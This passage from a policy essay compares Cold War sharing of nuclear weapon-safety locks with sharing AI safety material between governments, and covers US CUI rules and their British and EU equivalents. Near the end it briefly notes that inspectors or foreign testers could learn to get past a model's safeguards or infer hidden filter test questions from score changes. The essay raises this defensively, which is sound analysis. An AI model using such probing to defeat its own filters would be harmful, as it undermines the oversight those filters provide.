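It isn't clear when or how often American specialists gave France this kind of advice. By the end of 1974 the request was dormant. In 1975 Kissinger told President Gerald Ford that helping with warhead design would require a formal programme approved by Congress, and advised against pursuing it (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, 1975). That November an American official told a French one that the Atomic Energy Act was still an obstacle to helping with the trigger (Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze*, 1975).

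The political scientist Richard Ullman, who interviewed more than 100 former officials, wrote in 1989 that the United States gave France negative guidance. His sources also admitted that nobody really knew what American scientists had told their French colleagues over lunch. An agency that permits such conversations can limit the subjects discussed but has little control over what scientists say in reply.

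### What each method gives away

The United States also used simpler methods, describing the principle of PALs to France and sharing procedures. In June 1975 Ford extended the safety talks to underground testing, partly to persuade France to stop testing weapons in the atmosphere. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 299* allowed American officials to share information classified up to Secret, but not Restricted Data. The law that made information secret could therefore matter more to a foreign recipient than the level of classification.

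| Method | What the recipient gains | What the helper gives away | What the recipient has to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Describing the principle** | Knowledge that a solution exists and roughly how it works | Little, unless the idea itself is the secret | Nothing |
| **Negative guidance** | Knowledge of which approaches to abandon | More with every answer | Its own designs |
| **Sharing procedures** | A tested way to store, guard or test weapons | Some of its own routines | Usually something about its own practice |
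| **Supplying equipment** | A working product | Whatever the recipient can learn by taking it apart | Perhaps where and how it uses the equipment |

Describing the principle is the safest method when the recipient has good engineers. It would work badly for the Alder lock, because telling another government that cold releases the bolt would reveal most of the flaw. A procedure such as "keep the vault above 10°C" would reveal less and protect the other government's valuables better, though a clever reader might still ask why the temperature matters.

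### Ding's explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examined this history in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that the complexity of a safety technology affects whether a country can share it with a rival. A government can share a simple technology by describing it, but a complex one depends on practical know-how, so specialists from both sides have to talk at length and may reveal secrets about weapons in the process. Such talks require trust, which specialists build through earlier contact. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes from PALs that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

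The Soviet and Chinese cases fit this explanation fairly well. The early locks were simple enough for a general description to be useful. By the 1990s the more advanced PALs were closely tied to the warhead's design, and a useful answer might have revealed how the warhead worked. The French talks also fit, since the Americans agreed to explain the principles but not the details.

Another explanation is political. Kissinger wanted to use the nuclear aid to influence French policy in Europe, and said he wanted to make Galley "drool" for more. When relations worsened during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the Americans stopped discussing Galley's newest requests, although warheads had not become more complex since August. The safety talks, however, continued through 1974. Cooperation on safety may therefore survive a political quarrel better than other kinds of nuclear help, at least between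 allies.

Later cooperation with China is less encouraging. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, in a dialogue that began in 2018. Guarding nuclear material did not become more complex in those ten years, so complexity can't explain why the official cooperation stopped.

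The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly explains why the United States treated France and Pakistan differently. The treaty, in force since 1970, forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons. It counts only countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, which includes France and China but not Pakistan. A lock that made Pakistan's weapons easier to deploy might have counted as forbidden help. The Soviet disclosures came before the treaty. The treaty does not explain why the United States discussed PALs with France but refused China.

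Pakistan might also have refused an American lock, however simple, because it could not be sure what was inside. A description of the lock would have avoided this problem, since Pakistani engineers could have built it themselves.

Ding's distinction also needs care when applied to a list of warning signs, because simple information can still be dangerous. The temperature at which the Alder lock fails, for example, is a single number that anyone can pass on. Complexity determines how much contact a transfer requires, but an agency also has to consider what the recipient could do with the information.

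Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially since the locks, the laws and the political relationships all changed between the 1960s and the 2000s. Complexity seems to explain what form the help took better than whether a government offered it.

### Sending CUI to a foreign government

Today an American agency can share an unclassified list with a foreign government as CUI. Part 2002, as published in the eCFR, defines "foreign entity" to include governments, international organisations and private bodies abroad. The agency must still have a lawful government purpose and follow any dissemination controls and export rules.

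Section 2002.16 allows an agency to share a list with a foreign ministry on weaker terms than it must impose on an American company. The agency should sign an agreement with a foreign entity when feasible, but it only has to "encourage" the entity to protect the information under the CUI rules as far as possible. Agreements with "non-executive branch entities" must include three provisions, on handling, penalties and the reporting of failures, but the definition of that term excludes foreign entities.

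This flexibility makes sense, because the United States can't easily make another government obey its regulations. An agency therefore has to negotiate whatever protection it wants.

The agency may not create a separate system for protecting information it exchanges with foreign partners. If an agreement restricts unclassified information, the agency must use CUI markings on what it sends and receives, rather than older labels such as "Sensitive But Unclassified". The regulation cannot require the foreign government to use the same markings in its own files.

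### British and European equivalents

Britain and the European Union also protect information that falls below their higher levels of secrecy, but their categories don't match CUI exactly.

| | American CUI | British OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | EU sensitive non-classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basis** | A law, regulation or government-wide policy for each category | The government's security classification policy | For the European Commission, a 2015 decision on security, which covers information that is sensitive or that EU law requires it to protect |
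| **Place in the system** | Unclassified | A marking within OFFICIAL, the lowest of three classifications | Outside the classified levels |
| **Access** | A lawful government purpose, unless the underlying law or a dissemination control excludes the person | A need to know, usually after basic employment checks | A need to know |

A British official can mark a list OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE because releasing it might cause harm. An American official who expected the same harm would still have to find a category in the CUI Registry that covers it, so a new list may be easier to protect in Britain than in the United States.

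The word "unclassified" can also cause confusion. The 2020 agreement between Britain and the EU on classified information matches the British marking OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE to the EU's lowest classified level, RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED. A British list could therefore become classified when Britain sends it to the EU, even though a similar list written by the Commission would not be. Neither list would normally require a full security clearance.

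Britain, the EU and the United States do not appear to have a general agreement to treat CUI, OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and EU sensitive non-classified information as equivalent. An agency that shares a list should therefore describe the protection it wants in the sharing agreement instead of relying on the marking. The specimen terms for the Alder lock list could be a starting point.

The agreement should also cover public requests for shared documents. A CUI marking does not exempt a document from the US Freedom of Information Act, and a marking does not exempt one from the equivalent British or EU laws either. British law has an exemption for information that another state supplied in confidence, though officials may have to weigh it against the public interest. A British ministry might therefore be able to withhold an American list that the American agency would have to release.

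### What governments could share about AI

RAND accepts that the United States may want to make Chinese AI safer for its own protection, as it did with Soviet weapons. But it warns that technical help might also make Chinese AI more capable, and suggests that risk management protocols or incident reporting may be safer subjects for cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, however, finds that some technical research may be suitable for cooperation between rivals, namely work on shared protocols and on ways to verify what AI developers are doing.

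Both positions allow governments to share protocols. A government can explain how to report an AI incident without disclosing how a model works or which questions its filter flags. It could also explain the second step of the nuclear filter, in which a system reviews flagged conversations together, because Anthropic has already published the principle.

Verification is harder to judge. Each government would want to check the other's claims, but an inspector who can examine a model closely may learn how to copy it or get past its safeguards. The two governments could first develop verification methods on a model built for the purpose, with no secrets in it, and then decide whether to use those methods on real models.

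Some agreements require no technical exchange. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each country could make that commitment without showing the other any of its systems, though neither could easily check whether the other was keeping it.

Public evidence of governments exchanging restricted AI test material is scarce. In July 2025, government AI institutes from several countries, including Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Britain, reported on joint tests of AI agents that covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. No government appears to have announced in 2025 or 2026 that it had given another a controlled list of weapons questions. Such a transfer could have happened in secret, as Nixon's help to France did, which the public didn't learn about for nearly twenty years.

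If a government wanted to help another build a weapons filter, it could keep the list to itself, test the other government's filter and return only an overall score. It should also limit the number of tests, because the other government could otherwise change one part of its filter at a time and work out the test questions from the changes in the score.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Sharing a list of warning signs with a rival government is riskier than sharing the idea of a lock such as a PAL, which can be described without explaining how to build a bomb. The list contains some knowledge about weapons, so the risk is greater if that government lacks the weapon in question. A country that already has nuclear weapons would know most entries on a nuclear list, and the main danger would be a leak to someone else.

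Almost every government wants to prevent its own officers from using a nuclear weapon without orders, but a government might want a conversation filter for reasons other than safety, such as finding citizens who discuss forbidden political subjects. The American agency could withhold the list, but the method for building the filter would work for either purpose.

Nuclear weapons belong to a few governments, which can install the locks themselves. Private companies make most advanced AI models, so a government that received a safety method would still have to persuade or compel its companies to use it.

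AI also changes faster. The French safety talks began seven months after the Americans set their terms, and the weapons changed little in that time. An AI company may release several models in seven months, and people may find new ways around its filter within days. A government that hopes to share urgent warnings would have to agree on terms, contacts and a secure channel before it has anything to send.
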